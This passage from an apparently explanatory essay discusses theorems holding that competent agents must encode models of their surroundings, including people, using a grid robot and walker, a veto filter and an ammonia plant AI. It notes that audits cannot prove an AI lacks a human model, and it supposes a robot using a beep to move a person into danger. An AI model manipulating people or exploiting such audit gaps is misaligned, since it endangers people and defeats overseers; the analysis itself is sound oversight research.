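The third option is an external filter that vetoes dangerous actions, as when only the verifier has a model of humans. How much the robot still has to learn depends on how a veto affects it. If the filter silently redirects the robot to the safer cell, the robot gets the same result whatever it proposes, so it doesn't need to learn anything about the walker. If the filter makes the robot wait for a step, a robot with a deadline will do better by predicting vetoes. The filter is then part of the robot's surroundings, and the chance of a veto is one of the transition probabilities that a competent robot has to learn.

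In the grid, a robot could learn from the vetoes that the filter accepts the cell the walker isn't in. That would show that m is below 1/2, but not its exact value.

The 2025 theorem also applies to the planner and filter together. If the pair can handle every goal that involves the walker, it contains a model of her movements, even if the planner alone doesn't.

### When the task depends on people

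Now suppose there is no safety rule, but the robot drops its part whenever it runs into the walker. Its goal is to deliver the part undamaged in two steps. It has a 66% chance of success if it aims for B and a 34% chance if it aims for A. These are the same odds as before, so a competent robot would still have to learn how the walker moves, and its choices would reveal exactly as much about her movements.

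Much of the work at an ammonia plant requires an AI to predict what people will do, even without a casualty constraint. An AI that schedules deliveries has to predict when lorry drivers will arrive, and one that plans repairs has to know how quickly the night shift responds. For these tasks, the constraint adds only the knowledge that the work didn't already require, such as what concentration of ammonia injures people.

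Designing a catalyst is different, because nobody's behaviour affects whether the catalyst works. An AI could be excellent at it without having learned anything about people. This fits Shah's view that a system's modelling of humans depends mainly on its task. That view means that removing the casualty constraint would do little to stop an AI that runs a plant among people from modelling them.

### Movement, minds and what an audit can show

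The number m describes the walker's movements. One walker might toss a coin to decide where to go, and another might think about which shelf to check next. If both change cells with the same probability, the robot needs the same model for both. The 2025 theorem therefore doesn't imply that the robot has any model of the walker's mind.

The original theorem doesn't apply to a robot moving among real people, because their next step depends on things the robot can't see directly, such as where they are heading and whether they have noticed it. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables to be equally capable. Cifuentes extends the result to surroundings the agent can only partly observe, but a robot might still predict someone's next step from her previous ones without representing what she wants.

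The 2024 theorem comes closer to requiring a model of minds. Suppose that noticing the robot affects whether the walker steps in front of it, and that the robot has to cope with any change in how often people notice it, such as when the company issues headphones. The robot must then know how noticing it affects her movements, which is a small piece of psychology.

The robot may be able to manipulate the walker without a model of minds, though. Suppose it can beep, and a beep changes the chance that she moves. Under the 2025 theorem, a robot that is competent at every goal must have learned how much the beep changes that chance. It can then use the beep to move her out of the way, or into danger, without knowing why it works. The siren at the ammonia plant raises the same problem.

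The theorems also don't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the information in the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use the method to extract a capable agent's model and check its plans. Someone auditing a science-only AI might instead want evidence that the AI has no model of people, which the method can't provide. They acknowledge that an agent may have learned a good model and still plan badly, in which case its choices would understate what it had learned. So if a planner's choices reveal how the residents move, the auditor has found a human model, but the planner may still have one even if its choices reveal nothing.
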